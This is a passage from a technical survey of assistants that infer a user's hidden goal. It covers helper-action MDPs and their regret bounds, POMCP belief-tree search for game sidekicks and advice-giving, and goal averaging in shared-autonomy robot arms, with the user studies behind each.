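Fern and Tadepalli identified three features that make hidden-goal MDPs difficult. Users may act so poorly on their own that their actions reveal little about the goal, they may ignore help that would benefit them, and the assistant may make things worse. The *helper-action MDP* rules out all three.

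For each goal, the model lists the actions that the user considers acceptable in each state, meaning good ways of pursuing that goal without help. Each user action has a matching helper action. In the doorman task, for example, the assistant can open the door that the student was about to open. Every turn has the same structure:

1. The assistant offers one helper action.
2. If the matching user action is acceptable, the user takes it and saves one unit of effort.
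3. Otherwise, the user takes an acceptable action of their own, with no saving and no penalty.

The user can thus act competently without help, always accepts useful help, and loses nothing by ignoring unhelpful offers. An offer can influence which action the user takes, but it does not change the effects of that action. Autocomplete works roughly this way, since a typist can accept a suggested word or keep typing.

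Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete under these assumptions, because random events in the environment can replace the user's random choices. However, a simple rule has a performance guarantee.

### Counting rejected offers

*Regret* is the reward lost compared with an assistant that knows the goal. In a helper-action MDP, the user would accept every offer from such an assistant, so regret is the number of offers the user rejects.

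Fern and Tadepalli's myopic assistant starts with a prior probability for each goal. It rules out a goal when the user does something they would never do if they had that goal. For each action it could offer, it adds up the prior probabilities of the remaining goals for which the action is acceptable. It offers the action with the highest total.

The guarantee follows from what the assistant learns when the user rejects an offer. Let M be the total prior probability of the remaining goals, and let A be the part from goals for which the offered action is acceptable. The user rejects the offer and takes a different action, which is acceptable for goals with total probability B.

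- The rejection rules out every goal counted in A, because a user with one of those goals would have accepted. At most M − A remains.
- The user's own action rules out every goal not counted in B. At most B remains, and B is no larger than A because the assistant offered the action with the highest total.

What remains is therefore no larger than either M − A or A. Since these two add up to M, the smaller is at most M/2, and each rejection at least halves the remaining probability. It starts at 1 and never rises, so after n rejections it is at most 1/2ⁿ. The assistant never crosses off the user's true goal g, so the prior probability P(g) is also at most 1/2ⁿ. Rearranging gives:

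n ≤ log₂(1 / P(g))

Averaging this over all the goals gives the bound on expected regret:

expected regret ≤ Σ P(g) · log₂(1 / P(g))

The right-hand side is the *entropy* of the goal distribution, which measures the assistant's initial uncertainty about the goal in bits. Fern and colleagues relate the result to Littlestone's 1988 work on learners that predict labels one at a time and try to make few mistakes. In their setting, the assistant predicts the user's next action.

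For 226 equally likely folders, the number in the TaskTracer hierarchy, the bound is log₂(226), or about 7.8, so the user rejects at most seven offers. If the user wants one favorite folder half the time and each of the other 225 equally often the rest of the time, the entropy falls to about 4.9. The user then rejects at most one offer before reaching the favorite and at most eight before reaching any other folder.

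The bound does not depend on how long the task lasts. Seven rejections would be a small loss over a hundred steps, but reaching a folder took only 2.6 clicks on average even without an assistant, so we can infer almost nothing from a limit of seven about whether the assistant is useful for that task.

The assistant's method of tracking the user's goal is cruder than Bayes' rule, because it records only whether an action was possible under each goal and ignores how likely it was. The proof depends on this simplification, since its last step requires that the weight of the true goal never fall. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying by the probabilities of the user's actions would reduce that weight each time the user took an acceptable but unusual route. With the cruder method, the designer also doesn't need to estimate exact action probabilities, although the lists of acceptable actions must be right.

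No assistant can do much better in every helper-action MDP. Fern and Tadepalli imagined a path that forks in two at every step, with a different goal at the end of each branch and all goals equally likely. At each fork, any offer has a 50% chance of being wrong. With 256 goals there are eight forks, so every assistant's expected regret is at least 4, compared with an upper bound of 8. In general, this construction gives a lower bound of half the logarithm of the number of goals:

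expected regret ≥ log₂(number of goals) / 2

Fern and colleagues still listed the gap between the two bounds as an open problem in 2014.

### The cost of a wrong prior

An assistant rarely knows how often its user has each goal. Suppose the true distribution is P but the assistant uses Q. The halving argument still works with the probabilities in Q, so the number of rejections is at most log₂(1 / Q(g)). Averaging over the goals that the user really has gives:

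expected regret ≤ H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the true distribution. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(g) · log₂(P(g) / Q(g)), which is zero when P and Q are the same.

An assistant that does not know about the favorite folder might treat all 226 folders as equally likely. This raises its bound from 4.9 to 7.8, and the difference of 2.9 is the KL term. An advantage of an equal prior is that the number of rejections in every episode is at most the logarithm of the number of goals, whatever the true distribution.

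Overconfidence can raise the bound much further. Suppose the assistant gives one folder a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 225, when all are equally likely. The bound rises to about 14.4. The actual damage is smaller in this case. The user rejects no more than eight offers, because the first rejection rules out the favored folder and leaves at most 225 equally weighted ones. But if the assistant gives the user's real goal a probability of zero, there is no bound.

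The KL term covers only mistakes about how common each goal is. Fern and Tadepalli left the effects of other approximations for later work.

### Users with only one acceptable action

The myopic rule is exactly optimal if the user has only one acceptable action for each goal in each state. Such a user does the same thing whatever the assistant offers, so the offer can't affect where the user goes next or what the assistant learns. The assistant therefore gains nothing by looking beyond the current turn.

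When several actions are acceptable, the user takes whichever one the assistant offers, so the assistant can steer the user. For example, suppose there are four equally likely goals and a room with two doors, both acceptable for every goal. The first door leads to a hall where the routes to all four goals separate. The assistant's offer there is wrong with probability 3/4, but the user's reply reveals the goal, so the expected regret is 0.75. Behind the second door, the routes split in two at each of two successive forks. The assistant's offer at each fork is wrong half the time, so the expected regret is 1. The assistant should offer the first door, but the myopic rule gives both doors the same score.

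Fern and Tadepalli found a similar choice in a doorman map. Starting from the bottom-left square, the assistant can limit itself to one wrong door, whatever the student's destination. If it opens the door on the right first, it could open as many as two wrong doors.

They also showed how the difficulty of planning in helper-action MDPs depends on the number of acceptable actions:

| Acceptable actions per goal and state | Effects of actions | Aim | Result |
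|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Random | Highest expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Up to a fixed limit of two or more | Certain | Lowest worst-case regret | NP-complete |
| One | Certain | Lowest worst-case regret | Solvable in polynomial time |
| One | Random or certain | Highest expected reward | Myopic rule is optimal |

For the third row, the planner draws the routes to all the goals as a tree and works back from the ends. Each end has a worst-case regret of 0. At a fork, the planner takes the highest worst-case regret among the branches and adds 1 if two branches tie for it. The shape of the tree can matter more than the number of goals. If 226 folders branch off one at a time from a single long path, the assistant can keep offering the next step along the path, and the user will reject at most one offer. A tree of 256 goals that forks evenly has a worst-case regret of 8.

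### Where the bound does not apply

The guarantee covers this myopic rule but not the user-only rollouts in the experiments. In a helper-action MDP, an assistant using these rollouts offers the action the user is most likely to accept under the full goal belief, because the simulated user gets no help afterwards. The two methods may often choose the same action. The experiments also began with a Boltzmann user, who has some chance of taking any action under any goal, so an assistant with that user model would never rule out a goal. The theory makes the success of short-sighted help in the doorman task less surprising, but it doesn't predict the size of the savings.

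Wrong help can also do damage. With eight equally likely recipes, the bound would allow at most three rejected offers, but pouring a single wrong ingredient into the bowl could spoil the dish. Fern and colleagues did not let their kitchen assistant pour ingredients, because pouring is irreversible. Fetching an ingredient also fell outside the helper-action model, because the student could not simply ignore an unwanted one.

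Fern and Tadepalli suggested that the model also fits Microsoft's Paperclip, the best-known character of the Office Assistant. The Lumière study gives reason to doubt this, because wrong advice misled Excel users. Reading a suggestion also takes effort. If each wrong suggestion took as much effort as two clicks, seven would take as much as 14 clicks, and the myopic assistant would still make them because it always has to offer something.

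The bound can also fail when users ignore good help. Suppose one of the doorman students who kept to fixed routes wants gold and could go north or east equally well, but always goes north. If the assistant opens the east door and the student ignores it, the assistant rules out gold as the goal, and the bound no longer applies to that trip. A model that listed north as the student's only acceptable action would avoid this mistake, but the assistant would first have to learn the habit. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) uses a looser model, in which the assistant gives advice that the user can decline. The assistant doesn't know the user's reward or biases, so it can attribute a refusal to a bias rather than conclude that the advice was wrong for the goal.

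Noisy evidence requires a different kind of guarantee, because no single observation rules out a goal. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026) analyzed robots controlled by brain signals. A decoder guesses the user's goal at each step and is often wrong, and the robot pursues whichever goal is most probable given all the guesses so far. If every pair of goals produces different patterns of guesses, the expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the task lasts, but if two goals produce exactly the same pattern, regret grows in proportion to the task's length.

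The decoder's overall accuracy does not determine which of these happens. In simulations with four goals, Kim and colleagues compared five decoders that were each correct half the time. After 600 steps, total regret ranged from 22.7 to 162.6, depending on how well the decoder separated the two goals it confused most. Their analysis assumes that pursuing the wrong goal adds regret at every step. In a helper-action MDP, however, failing to tell two goals apart causes no regret as long as the same actions are acceptable for both.

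## Tree search over what the assistant may learn, from 2012

An assistant that looks only at the current turn has no reason to ask a question. It also can't weigh an irreversible action now against a better-informed one later. *Belief-tree search* lets it value questions and make this comparison by searching possible futures and updating its belief about the user's goal along each branch. The sparse sampling that Fern and colleagues used was an early form, but it spent as much computation on bad actions as on good ones. With 100 possible actions, a search of depth 2 and width 1 would need a million rollouts.

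*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), a search that concentrates on the actions that have done best so far. Silver and Veness used it to play a version of Pac-Man with about 10^56 states. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes POMCP as widely adopted. Researchers began to build assistants with it in 2012.

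### How the search works

Before each action, the assistant runs thousands of simulations. From these it builds a tree of histories, which are sequences of its own actions and the user's replies. A reply can be any user action, such as a click. Every simulation follows the same steps:

1. Draw a goal from the goal belief and keep it for the whole simulation.
2. Choose an assistant action by the upper-confidence rule below.
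3. Draw the user's reply from the user model for that goal, and follow the branch for that reply.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the history is new, then add it to the tree.
5. Finish with a rollout, in which a simple policy chooses the assistant's actions and the user model chooses the user's.
6. For each action along the path, update its average with the total reward that followed.

When time runs out, the assistant takes the action with the highest average. After the user replies, it keeps the matching branch and searches again from there.

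The rule in step 2 picks the action with the highest value of:

V(h, a) + c · √(ln N(h) / N(h, a))

V(h, a) is the average reward so far from taking action a after history h, with penalties counted as negative rewards. N(h) is the number of simulations that have reached h, and N(h, a) is the number that then took action a. The search tries untried actions first. The constant c scales a bonus that is larger for actions with fewer trials. When 100 simulations have reached h, an action with 10 trials gets a bonus of 0.68c, and one with 90 trials gets 0.23c. The search therefore mostly repeats actions that have worked well, but it still tries the alternatives from time to time.

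As in sparse sampling, the simulated assistant can't see the goal from step 1. But POMCP doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree, because the share of simulations in a branch that have a given goal approximates the probability Bayes' rule would give. In the earlier example, folders A and B were equally likely, and the user's click had probability 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B. Out of 1,000 simulations, about 500 draw each goal. About 300 of the A simulations and 200 of the B simulations then follow the branch for that click, so about 60% of the simulations there have goal A, which matches Bayes' rule. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a proof for a closely related search. When the real user clicks, the assistant can use the goals in that click's branch as its new belief about the goal.

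The user model therefore determines how often each branch comes up, simulates the user in the rollouts, and determines which goals remain in the belief after a real click. Silver and Veness proved that the averages converge to the exact values if the belief is correct and c is suitable. For an assistant, these are the values of helping the modeled user, who may differ from the real one.

### What an answer is worth

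Like sparse sampling, POMCP can find that asking (4 clicks) beats jumping to A (4.4) in the folder example. If the modeled user answers truthfully, every simulation in the branch for the answer "A" has goal A, and likewise for "B". The search soon chooses the right jump in each branch almost every time, so the average for asking approaches 4.

The early estimates are much worse. The first simulation to reach each answer goes straight into a rollout. If the simulated assistant does nothing during rollouts, asking scores 8, just as it did with the user-only rollout. The search then tries each possible second action once. Counting the question, the totals are 4 clicks for the right jump, 10 for the wrong one, 10 for a second question and 8 for waiting. Even if every later simulation made the right jump, asking would average 4 + 40/n clicks after n simulations. The average would fall below 4.4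 only after more than 100 simulations of asking, and a search with too small a bonus might stop trying the question before then.

Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found this problem in an agent that had to give up some reward each time it observed the reward from an action. A search closely related to POMCP made far too few observations, because its rollouts did not use what the agent had just learned. After one option had given a reward ten times out of ten in a simulation, the rollout was just as likely to choose the other. The rollout policy learned only from real observations, so it never improved if the agent made none. Schulze and Evans let the policy learn within each simulation as well, and averaged several rollouts before the search could dismiss an action. The new version was slower per rollout but nearly optimal on small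 problems.

The value of asking also depends on how reliable the modeled user's answers are. Suppose the user names the right folder with probability r, and the assistant jumps to whichever folder they name. The expected total is then 2 + 2r + 8(1 − r) = 10 − 6r clicks, which is 4.3 if r is 0.95 and 4.6 if r is 0.9. Jumping without asking takes 4.4 clicks, so asking is better only when r is above about 0.93. If the assistant models the user as someone who works alone and ignores it, the answer is worthless. Asking then takes 6.4 clicks, 2 for the question and 4.4 for the same uncertain jump, so the assistant will never ask, however deep it searches.

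### Sidekicks in cooperative games

*POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2012) applied POMCP to sidekicks, the computer-controlled allies in cooperative video games. The paper compared this approach in a pursuit game with planners that did not search over future beliefs. Macindoe's doctoral thesis, *Sidekick Agents for Sequential Planning Problems* (2013), reported experiments in three games, all with simulated players.

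In Cops and Robbers, the thesis's version of the pursuit game, a player and a sidekick try to catch a robber in a maze. The player has a particular robber in mind, and the sidekick can use a turn to ask which one. Some doors open in only one direction, so chasing the wrong robber can be hard to undo.

Macindoe first tried simpler planners, including goal averaging and a one-step lookahead. On one map, the one-step planner kept asking the player the same question. It calculated that going through a door would be terrible if it was wrong about the robber, and the player's answers never made it certain enough to go through. Its calculation assumed that it would follow a different rule on later turns, but it repeated the same lookahead each time. POMCP avoids such loops because it can search to the end of the game.

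Macindoe tested three versions of POMCP, with 50,000 simulations before each action and 100 games on each of five maps. In one user model, the player took the shortest path to their robber, with a 10% chance of a random move. The other model assumed that the player planned cooperatively with the sidekick. The simulated player in the tests took the shortest path.

| Version | User model | Can ask questions | Seconds per action |
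|---|---|---|---|
| POMCP | Shortest path | Yes | 1.4 |
| POMCP-NC | Shortest path | No | 1.9 |
| POMCP-Q | Cooperative planner | No | 8.9 |

The version with questions caught robbers fastest overall. On the four maps with doors, it always asked a question within its first four actions. The version without questions was only slightly slower on most maps, but on the fifth it often committed to a door before it had identified which robber the player wanted.

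POMCP-Q gives the fairest comparison with goal averaging, because both used the cooperative user model and neither could ask questions. They behaved similarly on four maps and POMCP-Q did much worse on the remaining one, so the deeper search alone didn't help. The advantage of the first two versions therefore seems to come from their more accurate user model and, for one of them, from asking questions.

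On the map where POMCP-Q failed, the cooperative model predicted that a player who wanted the red or yellow robber would wait for the sidekick to drive it closer, so any movement looked like evidence that the player wanted the blue one. But the simulated player walked toward their target whatever its color. The sidekick wrongly inferred that the target was blue, went through a one-way door and got stuck. The model also allowed the player to change targets, which made going through the door seem less of a commitment. Goal averaging, which assumed a fixed target, was more cautious. Macindoe suggested including both shortest-path and cooperative players in the model, but this would give the assistant more possibilities to track.

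Asking was not always better than waiting. On the fourth map, goal averaging did slightly better than two simple planners that asked before moving, because the player's first moves showed which robber they wanted. On the fifth map, waiting let the player wander up a central corridor, which led to a long chase. A planner that asked on its first turn took the best path almost every time.

In Collaborative Ghostbuster, where the sidekick herds ghosts toward the player and can easily correct a mistake, POMCP and goal averaging performed about equally. In Hidden Gold, two pirates search marked spots for treasure, and both must stand on the treasure to win. POMCP matched a hand-written strategy on three maps and did significantly better on the fourth, where it consistently checked two neighboring spots before a more distant one. POMCP took between 7.6 and 13.2 seconds per action, while a commercial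 game has only a few milliseconds available.

The search did worse on longer tasks. One larger Cops and Robbers map had 110 squares, so the positions of two players and three robbers gave 110^5, or about 16 billion, states. With 10,000 simulations per action, the pair caught the nearest robber in 22.4 steps on average, close to the minimum of 18. Catching the farthest took 104.6 steps, although 44 were enough. Ten times as many simulations reduced this only to 102.6 and raised the computing time from 1.8 to 16.4 seconds per action. On a map of 339 squares, the pair never caught the farthest robber, even with 31 seconds of computing per action.

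### Advice that the user can refuse

A sidekick that knows how its player behaves only has to infer what the player wants. The advice-giving assistant in De Peuter and Kaski's *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* also has to infer the user's biases during the task.

The modeled user first picks an action a of their own by the Boltzmann formula, and then compares it with the suggestion a′. The probability of switching is:

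P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ · (Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a))))

Q is the value as the user sees it, including any bias. With β₂ = 20, the user has a 0.88 probability of accepting a suggestion that seems 0.1 better, and a 0.12 probability of accepting one that seems 0.1 worse.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes a search that draws one possible environment for each simulation, much as POMCP draws a goal. De Peuter and Kaski adapted it to draw a complete user, with both a reward function and biases, and to simulate that user's responses to a series of suggestions. A suggestion helps the assistant tell different kinds of user apart if they would respond to it differently.

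The first task was to plan a day trip by choosing from 100 attractions. Simulated users differed in which of 20 topics interested them and how much they would pay. About half had an anchoring bias and refused to consider anything more than 500 meters from their current route.

Suppose such an assistant suggests a museum 2 kilometers away. It assigns probability 0.5 to the user enjoying museums and 0.5 to the user being anchored. An anchored user always refuses. An unanchored user accepts with probability 0.9 if they enjoy museums and 0.1 if they don't. After a refusal, the probability that the user enjoys museums falls from 0.5 to 0.37. An assistant that ignored anchoring would lower it to 0.1 and would probably stop suggesting museums, even those next to the route.

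De Peuter and Kaski ran the day-trip task 75 times to compare advice with several forms of automation, in which the program first learned from the user's actions or answers and then planned the trip itself. Advice started slowly because the user had to make every change, but from the 18th interaction onward it produced significantly better trips than any form of automation. An assistant that could also edit the trip directly took the lead from the 8th interaction, but the user could not stop it from making bad edits. Assistants that assumed everyone was anchored, or that nobody was, did significantly worse after 11 interactions than one that inferred each user's bias.

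In the second task, users decided how much of three products to make over 50 periods. They were biased towards overestimating or underestimating demand. De Peuter and Kaski ran this task 20 times.

| Inventory task | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| User alone | 123.7 |
| Automation that may hand control back | 163.1 |
| Automation after watching the user | 165.6 |
| Advice and automation | 175.0 |
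| Advice that assumes no bias | 175.5 |
| Advice that infers the bias | 185.5 |
| Automation that knows the true reward | 187.6 |

Advice performed almost as well as automation with full knowledge of the reward, but the user had to make all 50 decisions. If the user could spare little effort, automating immediately without consulting them was best. The automated assistant that could hand control back never did so in this task, apparently because its planner estimated that the benefit of watching the user for a turn would not make up for the loss from a worse decision.

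These results come from users whose behavior matched the assistant's model. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the model is wrong, and they noted earlier work showing that behavior alone cannot always separate a person's biases from their preferences. The search was also slow. It ran 750,000 simulations for each day-trip suggestion, looked only two suggestions ahead, and counted everything after that as zero instead of using rollouts. A run averaged 10 hours and 10 minutes of processor time, or about 20 minutes for each of its 30 interactions.

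### Users who forget what they have seen

Forgetting can also lead a user to make poor choices. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski simulated users who had to look at an object in one room of a maze and then walk to the matching object. At each step, the users had some chance of forgetting each sighting they remembered. Users with a 40% chance of forgetting looked at the object for longer, and those with a 70% chance went back to check. Users who immediately forgot everything guessed without looking.

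The assistant considered 11 possible rates of forgetting. For each, it kept a set of guesses about what the user currently remembered and gave more weight to guesses that explained the user's last move. Rates of 40% and 60% could produce similar behavior for a while, but the average error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps.

The assistant could stay silent, remind the user of something they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them where to go. The modeled user always believed a reminder, but followed directions only when unsure what to do. The assistant learned to give moderately forgetful users both reminders and directions, often just before they had to choose which way to go. It mostly gave directions to users who forgot at least 90% of the time, since they would probably forget a reminder before they could use it.

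Zhu and colleagues trained this policy by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through trial and error. Most of the computing is done before the task begins, whereas a tree search has to run before each hint. But they first had to compute how a user with each of the 11 rates would behave, which would be much harder with several kinds of bias at once.

### Too many users and too many replies

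Every assistant in this section needs a set of possible users to draw from. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning in Partially Observable Environments* (2023) explains that such planners can adapt quickly if the set is representative enough. But the possibilities multiply when the other agent's type, its past observations and the state of the world are all hidden.

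In the day-trip task, 20 topics give 2^20, or about a million, combinations of interests, even before counting budgets and biases. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant tracked 1,024 possible users and never replaced them during a trip, so it could represent at most 0.1% of the combinations. Toward the end of a trip, it was often confident but wrong about the user's preferences. Users could turn down its bad advice, which limited the damage.

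Replies can also be too varied. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) proves that a variant of POMCP turns into goal averaging when observations are continuous, like exact sensor readings. No two simulations produce the same reading, so each branch contains only one simulation. After a single step, the simulated planner then acts as if it knew the true state, as *Sparse tree search optimality guarantees in POMDPs with continuous observation spaces* (2019) explains.

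If the folder assistant recorded the cursor's exact path, for example, every simulated path would be different. The search would then score waiting at 3, as goal averaging did, so the assistant would wait when it should ask. Answers in the user's own words can cause the same problem. The designer can avoid it by grouping answers by meaning, so that every answer naming folder A leads to the same branch.

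Some recent searches reward information directly. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) describes an observer that chooses actions to become more certain of another agent's goal. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) builds a tree of clarifying questions, each of which splits the remaining possibilities, and picks the question with the highest expected information gain. Rewarding information suits a task whose only purpose is to identify something, but it can make an assistant ask too many questions. If folders A and B were side by side and one jump served both equally well, asking which one the user wanted would provide 0.97 bits and waste 2 clicks.

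## Averaging over goals as if the goal were about to be known, from 2015

The tree searches described above took from about a second to 20 minutes to choose one action, but a robot arm that someone steers with a joystick has to choose a new movement many times a second. In *shared autonomy*, the user and the robot's program control the arm together. For example, the user might push the joystick toward a cup while the program turns the hand to fit the handle. The program usually has to work out from the joystick movements which object the user wants.

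Many earlier systems predicted the most likely object and helped the user reach only that one. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) calls this approach predict-then-blend, because the program blends its own movement with the user's, often giving more help as it becomes more confident. The paper replaces this approach with goal averaging, which helps with all the possible objects at once. Its problem has the same structure as a hidden-goal MDP, except that positions and movements are continuous.

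### Moving the minimum inside the average

Let J(g, a, π) be the expected total cost if the user has goal g and the assistant takes action a now and follows policy π afterwards. The policy can respond to whatever the user does, but it can't look up the goal. The exact value of an action is the cost under the best such policy:

Q(a) = min over π of [ Σ P(g) · J(g, a, π) ]

Goal averaging does the two operations in the opposite order. It first finds the best policy for each goal, and then takes the average:

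H(a) = Σ P(g) · [ min over π of J(g, a, π) ]

The term in brackets is now the known-goal value. The first formula uses one policy for all goals, while the second uses a separate policy for each goal, which only an assistant that knew the goal could follow.

H(a) is therefore never higher than Q(a). Under any particular goal, the best single policy from the first formula costs at least as much as the policy designed for that goal, and this remains true after averaging over the goals. The two values are equal if the user's next action will reveal the goal, or if one policy is best for every goal.

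The name *hindsight optimization* refers to these plans, which the assistant could make only after learning the goal. Javdani and colleagues also call the method QMDP, citing *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). The method is appealing in practice because it replaces one hard problem with several ordinary ones that a computer can solve separately. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) uses this for self-driving cars. It samples possible situations from the car's current belief and, after the first action, plans for all of them in parallel.

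### How far off the estimate can be

The user-only rollout is an upper bound on the exact value, and goal averaging is a lower bound. If both use the same correct user model, the exact value lies between them, as it does in the folder example:

| Assistant's action now | Goal averaging (lower bound) | Exact value | User-only rollout (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Ask | 4 | 4 | 8 |
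| Jump to A | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Jump to B | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The assistant can use the two bounds to reject some actions without searching. Jumping to B takes at least 5.6 clicks and jumping to A takes at most 4.4, so the assistant can rule out B. It can't rule out waiting or asking, because their ranges include values below 4.4. A planner with spare time could search only those two actions.

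As before, an assistant that uses goal averaging alone waits instead of asking which folder is right. Its calculation assumes it will know the right folder on its next turn, so it gives the user's answer no value.

Varying the effort of answering shows how this distorts the choice. If answering takes e clicks' worth of effort, the exact value of asking is e + 2, which beats jumping to A whenever e is below 2.4. Goal averaging also scores asking at e + 2, but it scores waiting at 3, so the assistant asks only when e is below 1. Even then, it asks because passing the turn with a question takes the user less effort than passing it with a click.

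Javdani and colleagues accepted that the robot gives no value to gathering information, for two reasons. Someone steering an arm constantly provides new evidence, so the robot learns about the goal without having to seek evidence. They also expected users to be frustrated if the robot treated them as a source of answers, and a robot that gives information no value will never push against the user just to see how they react.

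The loss may also be small for a mathematical reason. Suppose a user chooses between two movements, and the wrong one is worse by d. A Boltzmann user picks the wrong one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(βd)), so a robot that follows the user loses d / (1 + exp(βd)) on average, which is never more than about 0.28/β. When d is large, the user rarely picks the wrong movement. When d is small, as it is for two cups standing side by side at the far end of a table, the user's joystick input is weak evidence of the goal, but the robot doesn't need to know the goal yet because both movements are almost equally good.

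This argument works for a joystick because the robot and the user choose between the same movements. In the folder example, the assistant has to choose between two very different jumps, but the user would make the same click for either goal, so the click doesn't help the assistant choose.

By contrast, the robot in *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) sometimes moves to a position where the user's next input will reveal more about the goal. The method balances these movements against ones that make progress. For instance, if two cups are in line with the arm, moving to one side would make the user steer differently for each.

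### Three ways to treat the user

Calculating an action's value for a known goal still requires predicting what the user will do in the rest of the task. Three methods of prediction are common.

The first way is to sample the user's actions from the user policy and average over many simulated futures. This is the standard form of goal averaging, and the only one to which the lower bound strictly applies. Suppose the user is in the right neighborhood and needs two correct clicks to reach the folder, but each click has a 0.2 chance of doing nothing. The sampled user takes 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 clicks on average.

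A method that needs less computation is to assume that the user always takes their most likely action. If the environment is predictable, there is then only one future to simulate for each goal. In the example, the most likely click is always the correct one, so the estimate is 2. This method ignores the user's occasional mistakes, which can matter a great deal if one is hard to undo.

The third way is to assume that the user lets go and the robot finishes the task. Javdani and colleagues used this version in their experiments. It is the reverse of the user-only rollout, in which the assistant stops and the user finishes. For a robot that moves toward an object at a known speed, a short formula gives the remaining cost without simulation. The method is unsuitable if only the user can do some steps, such as pouring in the kitchen task.

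The takeover version doesn't need a user policy for planning, so errors in that policy can't distort the estimated cost of reaching each object. It still needs one to update its belief about the goal. Javdani and colleagues assumed that the probability of a series of joystick inputs falls exponentially with its cost to the user, which is close to the Boltzmann formula, and updated the belief by Bayes' rule. If that model is wrong, the robot may head for the wrong cup even if it correctly calculates the cost of reaching each one.

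The robot also updated its belief about the user's goal only from the joystick inputs, not from the arm's movement. Otherwise, a robot that slightly favored one cup would move toward it, treat that movement as the user's choice, and become more confident without any new evidence from the user.

### From a belief to a movement

The cost in these experiments was the sum of two parts. One depended on how far the hand was from a suitable grasp and how long it took to get there, and the other was the squared difference between the robot's movement and the user's command. When the robot minimizes the total using a linear approximation of the future cost, it makes the movement the user asked for, plus a correction in the direction that lowers the average future cost fastest.

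Suppose the hand is midway between a cup on the left and a cup on the right, and a centimeter of progress toward either one saves the same amount. The correction is then proportional to the difference between the probabilities that the user wants each cup. It is zero at 0.5 and 0.5, a fifth of full strength at 0.6 and 0.4, and full strength at 1 and 0. This is much like predict-then-blend. But if both cups are straight ahead, moving forward helps with either, so the robot moves forward at full strength even when the cups are equally likely.

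This constant help can make it hard for users to switch goals. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) examines the method in a space without obstacles and shows that the robot heads for the average of the goal positions, weighted by their probabilities. The user steers by changing these probabilities. Because the belief adds up all past evidence, the delay in switching goals has no upper limit. For example, if each input is 1.5 times as likely under the goal it points to, ten inputs toward the left cup make it about 58 times as probable as the right one. A user who then decides on the right cup needs ten inputs toward it just to make the two equally likely again.

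### Grasping, feeding and gift-wrapping

Javdani and colleagues tested the method on 10 people who had experience in robotics but had never used the system. The participants steered a robot arm with two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup from a table. After some practice, each person grasped every object once with goal averaging and once with predict-then-blend. Half of them used goal averaging first. Both systems predicted the goal in the same way.

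People finished significantly faster (p = 0.006) and with significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021) when using goal averaging. Javdani and colleagues had expected them to prefer it too, but they tended to prefer blending. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they gave goal averaging an average of 4.1 out of 7 and blending 4.9. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer goal averaging), the average was 2.9. With only 10 people, neither difference from neutral was statistically significant.

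Participants felt more in control with blending, even though they recognized that goal averaging was quicker. One said that goal averaging seemed to have a mind of its own. Some who liked goal averaging began letting the robot do most of the moving and corrected it only when it headed for the wrong object. One of them never used the joystick in one direction because the robot always moved that way by itself. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. Neither habit fits the user model, in which people steer as though they had no help.

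The study doesn't fully separate the effect of goal averaging from the effect of helping earlier. Goal averaging helped from the start, but the blending system measured its confidence by the distance to the nearest grasp position and gave no help until the hand was close enough. A blending system that started earlier might have been faster, though it would have had to commit to one object on less evidence.

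Timing also mattered in a later feeding study, in which people used a robot arm to pick up bites of food with a fork. A predict-then-act system, which has to be confident about a single goal before it helps, provided help only 31% of the time. Bites on a plate are close together, so joystick input often doesn't show which one the user wants until the fork is almost there. But the fork has to be turned and brought near the plate for any bite, so a system that averages over goals can help with that from the start. Users commented that this early help was the most useful, because turning and moving the fork was the slowest part of the task.

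The same method can keep a robot out of someone's way. In a gift-wrapping study, the user wrapped one box while the robot had to stamp a different one. The user's first movements might show only that they were heading for the green box or the white one. A robot that waits for a confident prediction of a single goal can't act yet, but one that averages over goals can start moving toward the remaining boxes. *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* (Javdani, 2017) reported that people working with a robot that averaged over goals reached their own goals faster, with less input and less idle time, and had fewer collisions with the robot than when it used methods that predict a single goal.

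Later systems have used the goal belief in other ways. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a program that learns how much to blend, based on the probabilities of all the goals rather than only the most likely one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, still help with the most likely goal, but try to solve a problem that may have contributed to the discomfort in the grasping study: users can't see what the robot believes. Their robot favors movements that make its belief obvious, scoring each one by:

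log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | most similar other goal)

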